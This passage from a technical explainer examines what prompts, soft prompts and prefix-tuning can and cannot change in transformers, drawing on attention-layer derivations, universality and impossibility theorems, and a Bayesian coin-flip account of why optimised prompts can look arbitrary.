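with probability at least $1-\delta$. The guarantee holds for all prompts of that length at once, however an optimiser chose among them. For a 20-token prompt and a vocabulary of 32,000, keeping the difference below 10 points with 95% confidence takes about 176,000 examples. Agrawal and colleagues used a few hundred at most, with prompts far longer than 20 tokens, and many of their gains still carried over to new questions. A language model proposes only a tiny and mostly sensible fraction of all possible token sequences, which probably leaves much less room for overfitting than the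 bound allows.

The hardness theorem does affect how to interpret a failed search, because a search can fail even when a helpful prompt exists. On the 30 AIME problems, both GEPA and reinforcement learning ended about where they began. Training on two of the same problems then produced a system prompt that raised Qwen3-4B's score on AIME 2025 by 7 points.

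## What can a fragment change inside the model?

If an optimiser can't find a prompt for a task, either the search missed one that works or none exists. To judge which is more likely, it helps to know what a fragment can change inside the model. A fragment affects the query and the answer only through attention, because attention is the only step that moves information between positions. Petrov and colleagues worked out exactly what a prefix does to a single attention layer.

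### The effect on one attention layer

Put one prefix vector $s$ at position 0, before the query's tokens, and let $z_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}$ be the score between positions $i$ and $j$. Without the prefix, position $i$ gives token $j$ the attention

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{z_{ij}}}{\sum_{r \ge 1} e^{z_{ir}}}$$

The prefix leaves the numerator alone and adds one term, $e^{z_{i0}}$, to the denominator. If $a$ is the share of attention that now goes to the prefix, the attention on each of the query's tokens becomes

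$$\alpha'_{ij} = (1-a)\,\alpha_{ij}$$

Suppose the query has three tokens, and the exponentials of their scores are 6, 3 and 1, so they get attention of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Adding a prefix whose score has an exponential of 10 doubles the total to 20, so $a$ is 0.5 and the tokens get 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. The first token still gets twice as much as the second and six times as much as the third. A different prefix could shrink all three further, but no prefix can change these ratios.

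The layer's output changes in a similarly restricted way. Let $t$ be the original output, the weighted sum of the tokens' values, and let $W_V$ be the matrix that turns a vector into its value. With the prefix, the output is

$$t' = a\,W_V s + (1-a)\,t$$

The prefix therefore pulls the output towards $W_V s$, which is the same for every query. The query affects only how far the output moves, because $a$ depends on the query. For example, let the values be single numbers, with $W_V s = 5$. A query with $t = 15$ and $a = 0.5$ now gives 10, and one with $t = 25$ and $a = 0.2$ gives 21.

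Fine-tuning has no such restriction, because it can change the matrices that produce the query and key vectors. It can turn exponentials of 6, 3 and 1 into 1, 3 and 6, so that the third token gets the most attention instead of the least. It can also change $W_V$, which changes what each token contributes.

The derivation assumes that the query's tokens enter the layer with the same vectors as before. This is true at the first layer if the prefix doesn't alter the tokens' position information, because the vectors come straight from the embedding table. When Petrov and colleagues added a prefix to the first layer of LLaMA, the relative attention among the query's tokens stayed the same and the output moved in a constant direction, as the formula implies. Most layers have several attention heads, which perform this computation in parallel with different matrices, and the result applies to each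 head.

Because an exponential is always positive, $a$ is never zero, so even an untrained prefix takes some attention from the query. LoRA, by contrast, usually starts with one of its two matrices at zero, which leaves the original model unchanged until training begins. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore classifies a prefix as an extension of the network, not as a change that starts from its existing weights.

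A prefix of $n$ vectors moves the output towards a weighted average of $n$ values, and the weights can differ between queries, so a longer prefix allows more varied effects. In the prefixes that Petrov and colleagues trained, however, the distribution of attention over the prefix positions barely changed with the input. They suggest that each vector must meet two competing requirements, with a key that attracts attention and a value that moves the output in a useful direction.

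### What prefixes could and couldn't teach small models

To test how this affects learning, Petrov and colleagues trained small transformers on lists of ten digits and then tried to teach them other tasks. The table shows the share of lists the models got right after training for the target task.

| The model already knew | Target task | Prefix-tuning | Changing the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting upwards | Sorting downwards | 0% | 85% (full fine-tuning) |
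| Four tasks | Any one of the four | 90–98% | High |
| Four tasks | Sorting upwards, then adding 1 | 93% | Not reported |
| Four tasks | Double histogram | 1% | 92% (rank-1 LoRA) |

The model in the top row had one layer with one head. It had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and sorted 91% of lists correctly. After fine-tuning, it attended to the largest digits first but could no longer sort in ascending order. A prefix of one vector couldn't reverse the attention pattern. Given the list 2 6 0 1 4 6 3 0 1 2, the fine-tuned model's answer began 6 6 4 3, while the prefix-tuned model's began 0 0 0 1 3 3.

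The second experiment used a one-layer model with four heads, trained to sort digits in ascending order, sort them in descending order, add 1 to each or add 2 to each. Nothing in the input indicated which task to do, so the model chose more or less at random and was 22% to 25% accurate on each. Using a separate prefix for each task raised accuracy to at least 90%. One head had learned to attend to small digits first, another to large digits first, and the other two to the digits in order. The attention layer could therefore compute all four answers in parallel, leaving the feedforward step to select one.

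A shift in a fixed direction is enough to determine which task the model does. Without a prefix, the attention layer's output at the end of the list did not indicate which task the model was about to do. With the prefixes, the outputs formed a separate cluster for each task.

The last two tasks were new to the model, which this time had several layers. The first, sorting in ascending order and then adding 1, combines two skills from training, and a prefix of ten vectors was enough to make the model do both. The second, the double histogram, replaces each digit with the number of times it occurs, so 3 1 3 5 becomes 2 1 2 1. This requires finding matching digits and counting them, which none of the original tasks involved. A prefix of 12 vectors scored 0% on it despite having exactly as many trainable parameters as the rank-1 LoRA, so the number of parameters wasn't the obstacle. The task isn't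 inherently hard either, since a transformer with two layers and two heads can solve it exactly.

The LoRA changed only the feedforward matrices, not the attention matrices. The model still learned the task because the new feedforward steps altered the vectors that later attention layers received. A prefix also alters those vectors, so the one-layer result can't fully explain why the prefix failed.

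In these experiments, gradient descent couldn't find a short prefix for tasks that it easily learned by changing weights, but this doesn't prove that no suitable prefix exists. Even in the one-layer model, the term $(1-a)\,t$ carries information about the list, and the formula alone doesn't rule out a prefix that would make the feedforward step use that information differently.

### What changes with more layers

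A prefix can change the pattern of attention in the next layer. Petrov and colleagues show this by connecting two attention layers directly, without the feedforward step. Let $H$ be the matrix that combines the second layer's query and key weights. The original score between positions $i$ and $j$ is $t_i^\top H t_j$, leaving out a constant factor. If a prefix in the first layer takes a share $a_i$ of the attention from position $i$, and $\mu = W_V s$, the score becomes

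$$a_i a_j\,\mu^\top H \mu + (1-a_i)a_j\,t_i^\top H \mu + a_i(1-a_j)\,\mu^\top H t_j + (1-a_i)(1-a_j)\,t_i^\top H t_j$$

The term with $\mu^\top H t_j$ can favour some tokens over others. Suppose position $i$ originally gives two tokens scores of 2 and 1, so the first gets $e^1 \approx 2.7$ times as much attention as the second. Let every share be 0.5, and let $\mu^\top H t_j$ be 0 for the first token and 4 for the second. The terms ending in $\mu$ are the same for both tokens and cancel in the softmax. The remaining terms add up to $0.25 \times 0 + 0.25 \times 2 = 0.5$ for the first token and $0.25 \times 4 + 0.25 \times 1 = 1.25$ for the second, so the second now gets $e^{0.75} \approx 2.1$ times as much attention as the first. The claim that a prompt can't change what a model attends to is therefore exactly true only within one layer, for fixed inputs to that layer.

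A weaker limit remains because only the last term compares the content of position $i$ with that of position $j$, and that term still uses the original matrix $H$. Fine-tuning can replace $H$ with $H + \Delta H$, which allows the layer to make a new kind of comparison. A prefix might make the second layer favour large digits everywhere, but in a double histogram each position has to favour digits equal to its own. That requires comparing two tokens, which may be why prefix-tuning failed on this task.

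With more layers and the feedforward steps restored, the effects become too complex for a simple formula. Petrov and colleagues argue that training a prefix is still an inefficient way to learn, because a trained vector interacts with one token at a time, through a single number, and only the frozen weights mix information between tokens. They offer this as evidence rather than proof, and leave open how far the limits apply to large pretrained models. Those models have learned far more comparisons than a model trained to sort digits, so a prefix has much more to select from.

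Training vectors at every layer also helps. Li and Liang found that training them only at the input did significantly worse than prefix-tuning, which can redirect the computation at each layer.

### Before or after the query

Causal masking, which lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions, makes a prefix and a suffix behave differently even when they contain the same words.

If the instruction "list the deadlines" comes before a long email, every token of the email can attend to it, so the model can process the dates differently. The instruction's own vectors don't depend on the email. If the instruction comes after the email, the model processes the email exactly as it would without the instruction. But the instruction's tokens can now attend to the email, so after the first layer their vectors contain information about it. The model can use those vectors as well as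 the email itself when it answers.

| Fragment | Its vectors can depend on the query | It can change how the model processes the query |
|---|---|---|
| Text or soft prompt before the query | No | Yes |
| Vectors set at every layer, before the query | No | Yes |
| Text or soft prompt after the query | Yes, after the first layer | No |
| Vectors set at every layer, after the query | No | No |

Petrov and colleagues exempt text and soft suffixes from their result because the derivation needs $W_V s$ to be constant. It is constant in the first layer, but in later layers $s$ varies with the query, so a suffix can shift the output in a different direction for each query. The result still covers vectors that an optimiser sets after the query at every layer, since these are the same for every input. Whether soft suffixes are more expressive than soft prefixes is an open question. A suffix can respond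 to the query, but it can use only what the model extracted from the query without it.

Li and Liang's comparison of the two positions doesn't show how position affects a soft prompt, because they set the vectors at every layer. When those vectors came after the query, they couldn't influence how the model processed it, and because they were fixed, they couldn't change in response to it either. A soft suffix is set only at the input, so its activations in later layers can depend on the query.

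### Theorems that a prompt can produce almost any function

Several theorems seem to contradict these limits. One of the simplest also comes from Petrov and colleagues. Suppose the user supplies one token from a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, and the model has to reply with one token. There are $V^V$ possible rules that assign a reply to each user token, and a one-token text prompt can select at most $V$ of them. In a transformer that they designed for the purpose, one learned vector can select any of the $V^V$ rules.

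With $V = 3$, the rule "1 becomes 2, 2 becomes 3, 3 becomes 1" corresponds to the vector $(2/3,\ 3/3,\ 1/3)$. The model uses this vector as a lookup table and finds the entry for the user's token, so it needs no new pattern of attention. But trained models don't normally treat their input as a lookup table, and someone who already has all the right answers has little need for training.

Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, extend the idea to continuous functions from sequences to sequences. They round all inputs and outputs to a grid. If the grid has $n$ points, there are $n^n$ functions from the grid to itself, and the soft prompt acts as an index that selects one of them. Their transformer can approximate any Lipschitz function (one whose output changes at a limited rate as the input changes), but which transformer is needed depends on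 the precision required. Petrov (2025), in *Universal In-context Approximation*, objects that this lets the model memorise every possible mapping at that precision.

*Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) removed that dependence by showing that a single attention head of fixed size can approximate any continuous function on a sphere if the prefix is long enough. Each prefix vector stores the function's value at one location, and the query attends mostly to the nearest vector. For example, if a prefix stores the values 10, 20 and 30 at 0°, 120° and 240° on a circle, a query at 118° gives nearly all its attention to the vector at 120°, and the output is close to 20. Adding vectors makes the approximation more precise. For functions from sequences to sequences, the transformer's depth has to grow in proportion to the sequence length,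 but not with the precision.

This construction is consistent with the one-layer formula. The prefix receives nearly all the attention, so $a$ is close to 1 and the original output $t$ almost disappears. The output then depends mainly on how the query distributes its attention among the prefix's vectors, which the formula does not restrict. In the prefixes that Petrov and colleagues trained earlier, that distribution hardly varied, so ordinary training had not produced anything like this lookup.

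The prefix can also become impractically long. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Tuning Transformers* that one layer with one head is enough for universality, but their lower bound on the number of prompt vectors grows exponentially with the size of the input and with the precision.

### Programs as prompts

Text prompts also have a universality theorem. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, construct one finite transformer that can compute any computable function, given the right prompt for that function. Inputs can be arbitrarily long, so the prompt can't list an answer for every input.

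The prompt is a program, and the transformer works as its interpreter. A program operates on two tapes of zeros and ones, using instructions to move along a tape, write a digit, jump to another instruction depending on the current digit, or halt. A program that flips one digit needs five instructions (leaving aside how Qiu and colleagues encode the input):

1. If the digit is 1, jump to instruction 4.
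2. Write 1.
3. Halt.
4. Write 0.
5. Halt.

The transformer writes out a record of each step before giving its answer. At every step, it uses the record to determine its position in the program and the contents of the tapes, then carries out the next instruction. If a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, can compute a function in $t$ steps, the transformer needs at most on the order of $t \log t$ steps. The written steps are essential because a transformer that has to answer immediately can't compute some simple functions, such as whether a string contains an odd number of ones. Petrov and colleagues' digit models had to answer directly, so their failures don't show what a prompt could achieve by getting a model to write intermediate results.

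The proof assumes exact arithmetic and replaces the softmax with a rule that gives all attention to the highest score. It also sets no general limit on prompt length. Yu and colleagues prove that if prompt length may grow only polynomially with the length of the longest answer, then for certain sets of queries, no fixed transformer can produce every possible set of answers at a given loss.

The prompt combines operations that the weights already perform, both in Qiu and colleagues' interpreter and, on a much smaller scale, in the digit model when it sorted a list and added 1. The interpreter's operations are general enough to build any program, but the digit model's operations didn't include matching or counting.

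### Two examples that no prompt can fit

Wang and colleagues also prove that, for a single-layer transformer that meets certain conditions on its size and feedforward step, there are two training examples that no soft prompt of any length can make the model reproduce. The queries have two tokens each and end in the same token, and the model must produce the right output at that last position.

Suppose the attention outputs at the last position are −1 and 1 without a prompt, and the correct answers require −2 and 2. Since both queries end in the same token, that position divides its attention among the prompt's vectors in the same way in both cases. The prompt therefore contributes the same average value $u$ to both. The results are

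$$(1-a_1)(-1) + a_1 u \quad\text{and}\quad (1-a_2)(1) + a_2 u$$

The left-hand result can be −2 only if $u$ is below −2, and the other can be 2 only if $u$ is above 2. No $u$ satisfies both, and a longer prompt doesn't help because it still contributes a single $u$.

Changing the feedforward step solves the problem easily because the two attention outputs differ, so the new step can map each to its target. Wang and colleagues confirmed this on three such datasets. Lengthening the prompt stopped reducing the error after a certain point, while training the feedforward step brought it almost to zero.

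They also compare how many parameters each method needs. For any single-layer transformer with vectors of $d$ numbers, there is a set of $n$ examples, with $n$ less than $d$, that a soft prompt can memorise only if it has at least $n$ vectors, or $nd$ trainable numbers. LoRA can memorise $n$ examples with a number of parameters proportional to $nd$, provided the feedforward step is wide enough. Up to a constant factor, a soft prompt therefore needs at least as many parameters as LoRA on such data.

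The limit is much weaker for deeper models. Wang and colleagues show that if every attention and feedforward step has a Lipschitz constant below 1, two different inputs cannot produce identical outputs, so no prompt can make the model memorise examples that require this. But a practical classifier only has to choose the same word for both inputs, which doesn't require identical output vectors. Large prompt vectors can also break the Lipschitz condition. When Wang and colleagues trained a soft prompt for LLaMA-7B, the prompt's norm kept growing until the training loss levelled off.

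Later results differ on how quickly capacity grows with prompt length. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) proves that the number of items a transformer can memorise from a prompt grows at most linearly with the prompt's length, and that the amount of new information it can learn is limited however long the prompt is. *Prompt Tuning Transformers for Data Memorization* proves that a transformer of constant size can memorise $n$ examples of sequence length $N$ with a prompt of roughly $\sqrt{nN}$ vectors, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 10,000 examples of length 100, that is about 1,000 vectors. At a fixed sequence length, this capacity grows faster than linearly, so the two theorems must rest on different assumptions. The transformer in the second theorem generates its output over several steps, which may explain some of the difference.

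### Designed weights and given weights

Most of the apparent contradiction comes from different assumptions about the weights. In a typical universality theorem, the weights can be chosen so that the transformer can approximate any function in a large class, given the right prompt. Wang and colleagues prove such a theorem, and in the same paper they prove that when a one-layer transformer's weights are already fixed, there are examples that no prompt can make it fit.

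Petrov says in his thesis that he set out to prove that prompting has a fundamental limit but ended up disproving it. The attention result still holds. A prompt can't change how a layer distributes its attention over given query vectors, but a suitable model can get around this by using the query to look things up in the prompt. He also proves universality for recurrent networks, which have no attention.

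But the weights don't always need to be designed. In *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, Hsu and Lai (2026) study a single attention layer with random, untrained weights. For almost any draw of the weights, they can construct a soft prompt that makes the layer approximate a given function from a broad class, which includes every Lipschitz function on a bounded smooth surface.

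Their construction uses a standard statistical method, kernel regression, which estimates a function at $x$ by averaging its known values $y_i$ at nearby points $x_i$. The weight on each $y_i$ is proportional to $\exp(-\lVert x - x_i\rVert^2/2h^2)$, where $h$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The exponent expands to

$$\frac{x \cdot x_i}{h^2} - \frac{\lVert x_i\rVert^2}{2h^2} - \frac{\lVert x\rVert^2}{2h^2}$$

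The last part is the same for every $i$, so it cancels in the softmax. The rest is a linear function of $x$, as is the attention score between the query and a fixed prompt vector. Each prompt vector therefore only has to satisfy two groups of linear equations, one that gives it the right score and one that gives it the value $y_i$. With random matrices, these equations almost always have a solution if the vectors have enough dimensions. Raising all the prompt's scores together makes the query's attention to itself negligible.

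This works for a query of one token, where there is no attention between query tokens for the prompt to change. In Wang and colleagues' impossible examples, the answer depends on an earlier token while the last one stays the same, and the frozen weights alone determine how information passes between the two. Whether a soft prompt can succeed may therefore depend less on whether someone designed the weights than on whether the weights already combine the parts of the query that determine the answer. If they do, the prompt can in principle act as a lookup table on the combined result.

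Hsu and Lai's prompt also has to contain the function, represented by many of its known values. Their error bound shrinks with prompt length $n$ at a rate that depends on the number of dimensions in which the input varies. For a Lipschitz function of ten dimensions, the rate is $n^{-1/6}$, so halving the bound takes 64 times as many vectors. The vectors' norms also have to grow. Petrov notes that his proofs for transformers rely on scaling inputs freely, which normalisation in real models hinders. He also ignores the limits of numerical precision.

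None of these theorems shows that training on ordinary text produces a model with this flexibility, or that an optimiser could find the necessary prompt. The survey *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures* (2025) makes the same point about learnability when discussing prefix-tuning. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) argue from a Bayesian analysis that some limits on prompting can be overcome only by changing the weights.

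Translation has provided a partial test on large models. In 2023, Petrov and colleagues predicted that a model couldn't learn to translate a language absent from its training data from examples in its prompt. Petrov's thesis describes later work with Kalamang, a language with a single published grammar book. Large commercial models came close to human performance when their prompts included parts of the book. The prompt had made a new task possible, but the models seem to have relied mainly on the book's example sentences and their translations. Further experiments found that they made little effective use of the grammatical explanations.

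## Which behaviours can a prompt select, and which need new weights?

The universality theorems describe what a transformer could do with suitable weights. Genewein and colleagues instead consider how a model gets its weights. They argue that training on sequences from many sources makes a model approximate a Bayesian predictor, which infers where the text so far probably came from and predicts the next token accordingly. On this account, a prompt is evidence about the source. It can change how probable each source is, but it can't add a source that was missing from training.

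### Training as inference about sources

A source is anything that produces sequences with their own regularities, such as an author, a genre or a type of puzzle. Genewein and colleagues call each source a task and label it $\tau$. To train a network, they pick a task at random, generate a sequence from it and adjust the network's weights to reduce the log loss, which is minus the log-probability of the whole sequence. The network never receives the task's label, so to predict well it must infer the task from the earlier tokens.

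Statisticians describe this kind of inference with three terms.

- The **prior** $P(\tau)$ is the probability of each task before any tokens arrive. It reflects how often the task occurs in training.
- The **posterior** $P(\tau \mid s)$ is the probability of each task given a sequence $s$, such as a prompt.
- The **support** is the set of tasks whose prior probability is above zero.

Bayes' rule connects them:

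$$P(\tau \mid s) = \frac{P(s \mid \tau)\,P(\tau)}{\sum_{\tau'} P(s \mid \tau')\,P(\tau')}$$

Because the rule multiplies by the prior, a task with a prior of zero keeps a posterior of zero whatever the prompt contains. The best possible prediction of the next token $x$ averages the predictions for all the tasks, weighted by the posterior:

$$\xi(x \mid s) = \sum_\tau P(x \mid s, \tau)\,P(\tau \mid s)$$

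A network's expected log loss exceeds that of $\xi$ by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between $\xi$ and the network's predictions, which is zero only when the two are identical. A sufficiently flexible network trained to the minimum loss must therefore predict as $\xi$ does. It then adapts to each new sequence through its activations, while its weights stay fixed.

### The coin example

With coin flips, it is possible to calculate all of this exactly. Suppose each training sequence consists of flips of one coin, and the coin's probability of heads, $\tau$, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A prompt of $L$ flips with $h$ heads has probability $\tau^h(1-\tau)^{L-h}$. The prior is uniform, so the posterior is proportional to the same expression. Averaging $\tau$ over the posterior gives the probability that the next flip is heads:

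$$\frac{\int_0^1 \tau^{h+1}(1-\tau)^{L-h}\,d\tau}{\int_0^1 \tau^{h}(1-\tau)^{L-h}\,d\tau} = \frac{h+1}{L+2}$$

With no prompt, this is 1/2. The uniform prior has the same effect as starting the count with one head and one tail.

Suppose someone wants the predictor to behave as if the coin's probability of heads were 0.2. A prompt of three tails achieves this, since $(0+1)/(3+2) = 0.2$, but if the next flip is heads, the prediction jumps to $2/6$, or about 0.33. A prompt of 98 flips with 19 heads also gives $20/100 = 0.2$, but this prediction is much more stable, because one further head moves it only to $21/101$, or about 0.208. In general, after a prompt of $L$ flips the variance of the posterior is at most $1/(4L)$, so it shrinks towards zero as the prompt gets longer.

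### What a text prompt can select

Genewein and colleagues show that a text prompt can make an ideal predictor nearly optimal if the target is a single task in the support of the training distribution. A long enough prompt can then concentrate the posterior on that task, so the model predicts almost as well as if it had known the task from the start. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a prompt may also work in some other cases.

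Prompting can fail if the target is a mixture of tasks. Suppose each sequence is generated by flipping one of two coins, chosen with equal probability, that land heads 20% and 80% of the time. A good predictor should start by giving heads a probability of 0.5, then quickly infer which coin is being flipped. After one head, the posterior probability of the 80% coin is 0.8, so the predicted probability of heads on the next flip should be $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$.

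To behave this way, a predictor trained on all coins would need a posterior with two peaks, at 0.2 and 0.8. No sequence of flips can produce one. The logarithm of the posterior is, apart from a constant,

$$h \ln \tau + (L-h)\ln(1-\tau)$$

This curve bends downwards everywhere, so it has a single peak, at $h/L$. A prompt of five heads and five tails puts the peak at 0.5, where the posterior is about nine times as high as at 0.2 or 0.8. The first prediction is still correct, at 0.5. But after one head the predictor moves only to $7/13$ (about 0.54), because the prompt was strong evidence for a fair coin. Without the prompt it would have moved to 0.67, much closer to the right answer.

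The result depends on the prior. If the training data had contained only two coins, with probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, a prompt with equal numbers of heads and tails would leave both coins equally likely. An unusual prompt can make a predictor less certain about the task. Suppose 99% of training sequences came from a fair coin and 1% from a coin that always lands tails. Seven tails in a row would raise the probability of the always-tails coin from 1% to about 56%, making the two coins almost equally likely. On average, though, prompts narrow the range of likely tasks.

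Genewein and colleagues also construct training distributions that avoid the problem. In one, each sequence opens with a program that specifies a mixture of coins, and the rest of the sequence follows that mixture. A prompt can then select any mixture by stating the right program. They consider the construction artificial, but it suggests how a language model might also avoid the limit. If a model has learned to follow instructions such as "choose one of these two characters at random and stay in that role", the whole mixture may count as a single task that it has already learned.

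Solomonoff's predictor is an idealised Bayesian mixture over all computable distributions. A prompt can make it approximate any of them, but the prompt may have to be very long. Whether short prompts would be enough is an open problem.

Prompting can also fail when a task is substantially new. For a predictor trained on coins of every bias, a sequence that strictly alternates between heads and tails is such a task, whereas a coin with an unfamiliar bias is not, because the predictor can handle any bias. After 98 alternating flips, the predictor has counted 49 heads and still gives heads a probability of exactly 0.5, although the pattern is obvious. The order of the flips didn't matter in any of its training tasks, so it didn't learn to use it. Similarly, no prefix that Petrov and colleagues trained could teach a digit-sorting model to count repeated digits.

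Changing the weights can overcome both limits. Further training on the two-coin mixture would replace the uniform prior with one that contains only those two coins, and further training on alternating sequences would teach the network to use the order.

### Testing the limits on small networks

Genewein and colleagues tested these predictions on two small networks, a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and an LSTM. An LSTM is an older design that reads one token at a time and keeps a running memory. They trained each network on sequences of 100 flips from coins with random biases. They then tuned either a prefix or the weights for a new target, using 256,000 sequences of 50 flips, and repeated each tuning run ten times.

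The experiments measured performance by regret, which is the extra log loss over a whole sequence compared with a predictor that knows the coin's bias. For an ideal Bayesian predictor, regret can be calculated exactly from the coin formula. With a uniform prior and no prompt, the predictor assigns equal probability to every possible number of heads in $N$ flips, so its regret is $\ln(N+1)$ minus the entropy of the number of heads under the coin's true bias. For 50 flips of a coin with a 0.2 chance of heads, this is $3.932 - 2.455 = 1.477$. The table gives the regret over 50 flips for the two target coins.

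| Ideal predictor | One coin (0.2) | Even mixture of two coins (0.2 and 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior, no prompt | 1.48 | 1.48 |
| Uniform prior, best text prompt of six flips | 0.57 | 1.96 |
| Best possible for the target | 0 | 0.69 |

For the single coin, the best prompt of six flips contains one head and five tails. It removes more than half of the regret, and the prompt of 98 flips with 19 heads would reduce it to about 0.04. For the mixture, the best prompt of six flips contains three heads and three tails, and it does worse than no prompt. Even the best possible predictor has a regret of 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, because it has to infer which of two equally likely coins is being flipped.

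In the experiments with real networks, Genewein and colleagues compared four kinds of prefix, each with six positions. The first was a text prompt, which they chose by testing all 64 sequences of six coin flips. The second was a soft prompt, made of learned vectors in the 128-dimensional embedding space. The other two used learned vectors in the two-dimensional token space, either restricted to blends of heads and tails or free to take any values.

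For the single coin, only the soft prompt reached optimal performance, and it did so on both networks. It beat every text prompt of the same length. It also worked well on sequences of 200 flips, four times as long as those used for tuning. Most of the methods that changed weights also did very well.

None of the prefixes reached optimal performance on the mixture. The soft prompt improved on the untuned network, but extending it from 6 vectors to 25 made little difference. Full fine-tuning succeeded on both networks, as did LoRA on the transformer, the only network on which it was tested. On the LSTM, two of the three methods that changed only the input or output embeddings also succeeded.

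The theory covers only text prompts, so this failure of the soft prompt doesn't follow from it. A soft prompt can put a network into an internal state that no sequence of flips would produce. Genewein and colleagues confirmed this by plotting the networks' activations in two dimensions. For ordinary flips, one direction tracked the number of flips so far and the other the ratio of heads to tails. Some soft prefixes moved the transformer's activations well outside the usual region, yet its later predictions remained stable. Such a prompt might in principle have produced the two-coin behaviour. The experiments show only that gradient descent, using up to 25 vectors, didn't find one that did.

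### Soft prompts for untrained networks

Most surprisingly, Genewein and colleagues found that a soft prompt of six vectors could make a transformer with random weights predict coin flips nearly optimally, even though an untrained network has no prior over tasks for a prompt to update. This worked for a coin with a random bias, and somewhat less closely for the mixture of two coins. The best strategy for a random bias is the counting rule $(h+1)/(L+2)$, so the prompted network had to keep something close to a running count.

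Performance fell quickly beyond 50 flips, the length used for tuning, so the network had not learned a general counting rule. The other prefixes had little effect on the untrained transformer, and soft prompts had very little effect on an untrained LSTM. LoRA was very effective on the transformer.

Attention may explain the difference between the two networks. Even a random attention layer averages over earlier positions, and this task requires little more than an average of past flips. Hsu and Lai's theorem about random attention layers is consistent with this explanation, although they constructed their prompts by solving equations, whereas gradient descent found the prompts here.

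Genewein and colleagues expect soft prompts to outperform optimised text in large models if there are enough examples for tuning. But they warn that part of the soft prompt's advantage in their experiments may come from using a 128-dimensional embedding space with a vocabulary of only two tokens. This gave learned embeddings far more freedom than learned blends of tokens. Large language models, by contrast, usually have many more vocabulary tokens than embedding dimensions.

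### Why good prompts are hard to guess

Even when a suitable text prompt exists, it may not resemble the task. Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Why Is Prompting Hard?*, using more than 1,000 small predictors and over 250,000 prompt searches. They tested every possible prompt up to a given length, so a weak search method couldn't explain any strange results.

Suppose the training data come from two coins, which land heads 20% and 70% of the time, and the target is the 70% coin. The best prompt consists entirely of heads, rather than about 70% heads, because this rules out the 20% coin as quickly as possible. The predicted probability of heads still can't exceed 70%, because no coin in the training data lands heads more often than that. After five heads, the predictor gives the next head a probability of 0.699, compared with 0.629 after three heads and two tails.

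The best prompt is less intuitive when the target is a coin with a 60% chance of heads, which is not in the training data. For predicting a single flip, the best prompt of up to nine flips has two heads and one tail. If the limit is between 10 and 34 flips, the best prompt has five heads and five tails. This even split works because it leaves a probability of about 0.80 on the coin with a 70% chance of heads and 0.20 on the coin with a 20% chance, which gives a weighted average of 0.598.

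This also helps explain why short prompts can seem to work best. In the same example, raising the limit from 10 flips to 34 doesn't change the best prompt, but at 35 the best prompt becomes one with 19 heads and 16 tails. A researcher who tested lengths only up to 34 might wrongly conclude that longer prompts are useless.

With a uniform prior, the best prompts look more like the task, although they still compensate for the prior. For example, the best prompt of up to ten flips for getting a 70% chance of heads on the next flip is six heads and two tails, since $(6+1)/(8+2) = 0.7$. If the training data favour tails, the prompt needs extra heads. With one such prior and the same limit, the best prompt for predicting the next ten flips had eight heads and two tails.

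In all these cases, anyone who knew the training distribution could work out why the best prompt works best, but the prompt would look arbitrary to anyone who didn't. Wenliang and colleagues argue that the odd wording of some optimised prompts for language models may have a similar explanation.

### Why more data may not identify the best prompt

The prompt that scores best on a sample of data may also not be the best one overall. In the example with the 20% and 70% coins, many prompts perform almost as well as the best one, so chance variation in the data can change which comes first. If ten flips of the 70% coin give six heads, a prompt of two heads and one tail will score better than a prompt of five heads, because it predicts heads with probability 0.611, which is closer to the sample frequency of 0.6.

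Wenliang and colleagues derive a formula for the probability that a search picks the right prompt when each example is a single flip. For prompts of up to five flips, the formula gives 65% with a sample of 10 examples, 55% with 100 and 68% with 10,000. More data brings the chosen prompt's performance closer to that of the best prompt, but it doesn't steadily raise the chance of finding the best prompt itself. This hardly matters to someone who only wants good predictions, but it matters more to someone who reads the optimised prompt to learn about the task, because two equally careful searches may return different prompts.

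### When expert examples are not the best prompt

A common way to get expert behaviour from a model is to put examples of it in the prompt. Wenliang and colleagues tested this on a simple game in which a player repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. They trained predictors on the choices of players ranging from random guessers to experts using a strategy called Thompson sampling. Each training sequence began with eight choices and their results, followed by 300 choices by an equally skilled player on two new machines. A predictor could therefore infer the player's skill from the opening, but nothing about the new machines.

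Prompts taken from expert play led to lower winnings than the best prompts the search found, and lower than a handwritten prompt in which the player stuck to the machine that paid out and never explored. The best prompts also showed little exploration, although a good player needs to explore new machines. The best prompt matched the winnings from expert examples with only a quarter of their length.

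The likely reason is the same as for the all-heads prompt. An expert's eight choices may look much like a mediocre player's, so they are weak evidence of skill. An exaggerated example can separate experts from other players more clearly, even if real experts seldom play that way. But finding such a prompt took a lot of computation. Even with as many as 100,000 simulated games to evaluate each candidate, the search identified one of the best prompts only about 80% of the time.

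Wenliang and colleagues also ran a limited test on language models. They fine-tuned GPT-2, from 2019, and the newer Gemma-3 on film reviews. They then had Gemini 2.5 Pro write many prompts meant to elicit positive or negative reviews, and measured how well each prompt helped the models predict real ones. The best prompt's sentiment didn't always match that of the reviews, and the best prompts tended to be very short. The search rarely identified the best prompt with 250 reviews, and needed about 1,700 to find it half the time. These results resemble those for coins, but they can't confirm the explanation, because nobody knows what an ideal Bayesian predictor of film reviews would do. Longer prompts may also have done badly simply because they included details that didn't fit some reviews, such as praise for the animation when the film was live-action.

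### How far the account applies to large models

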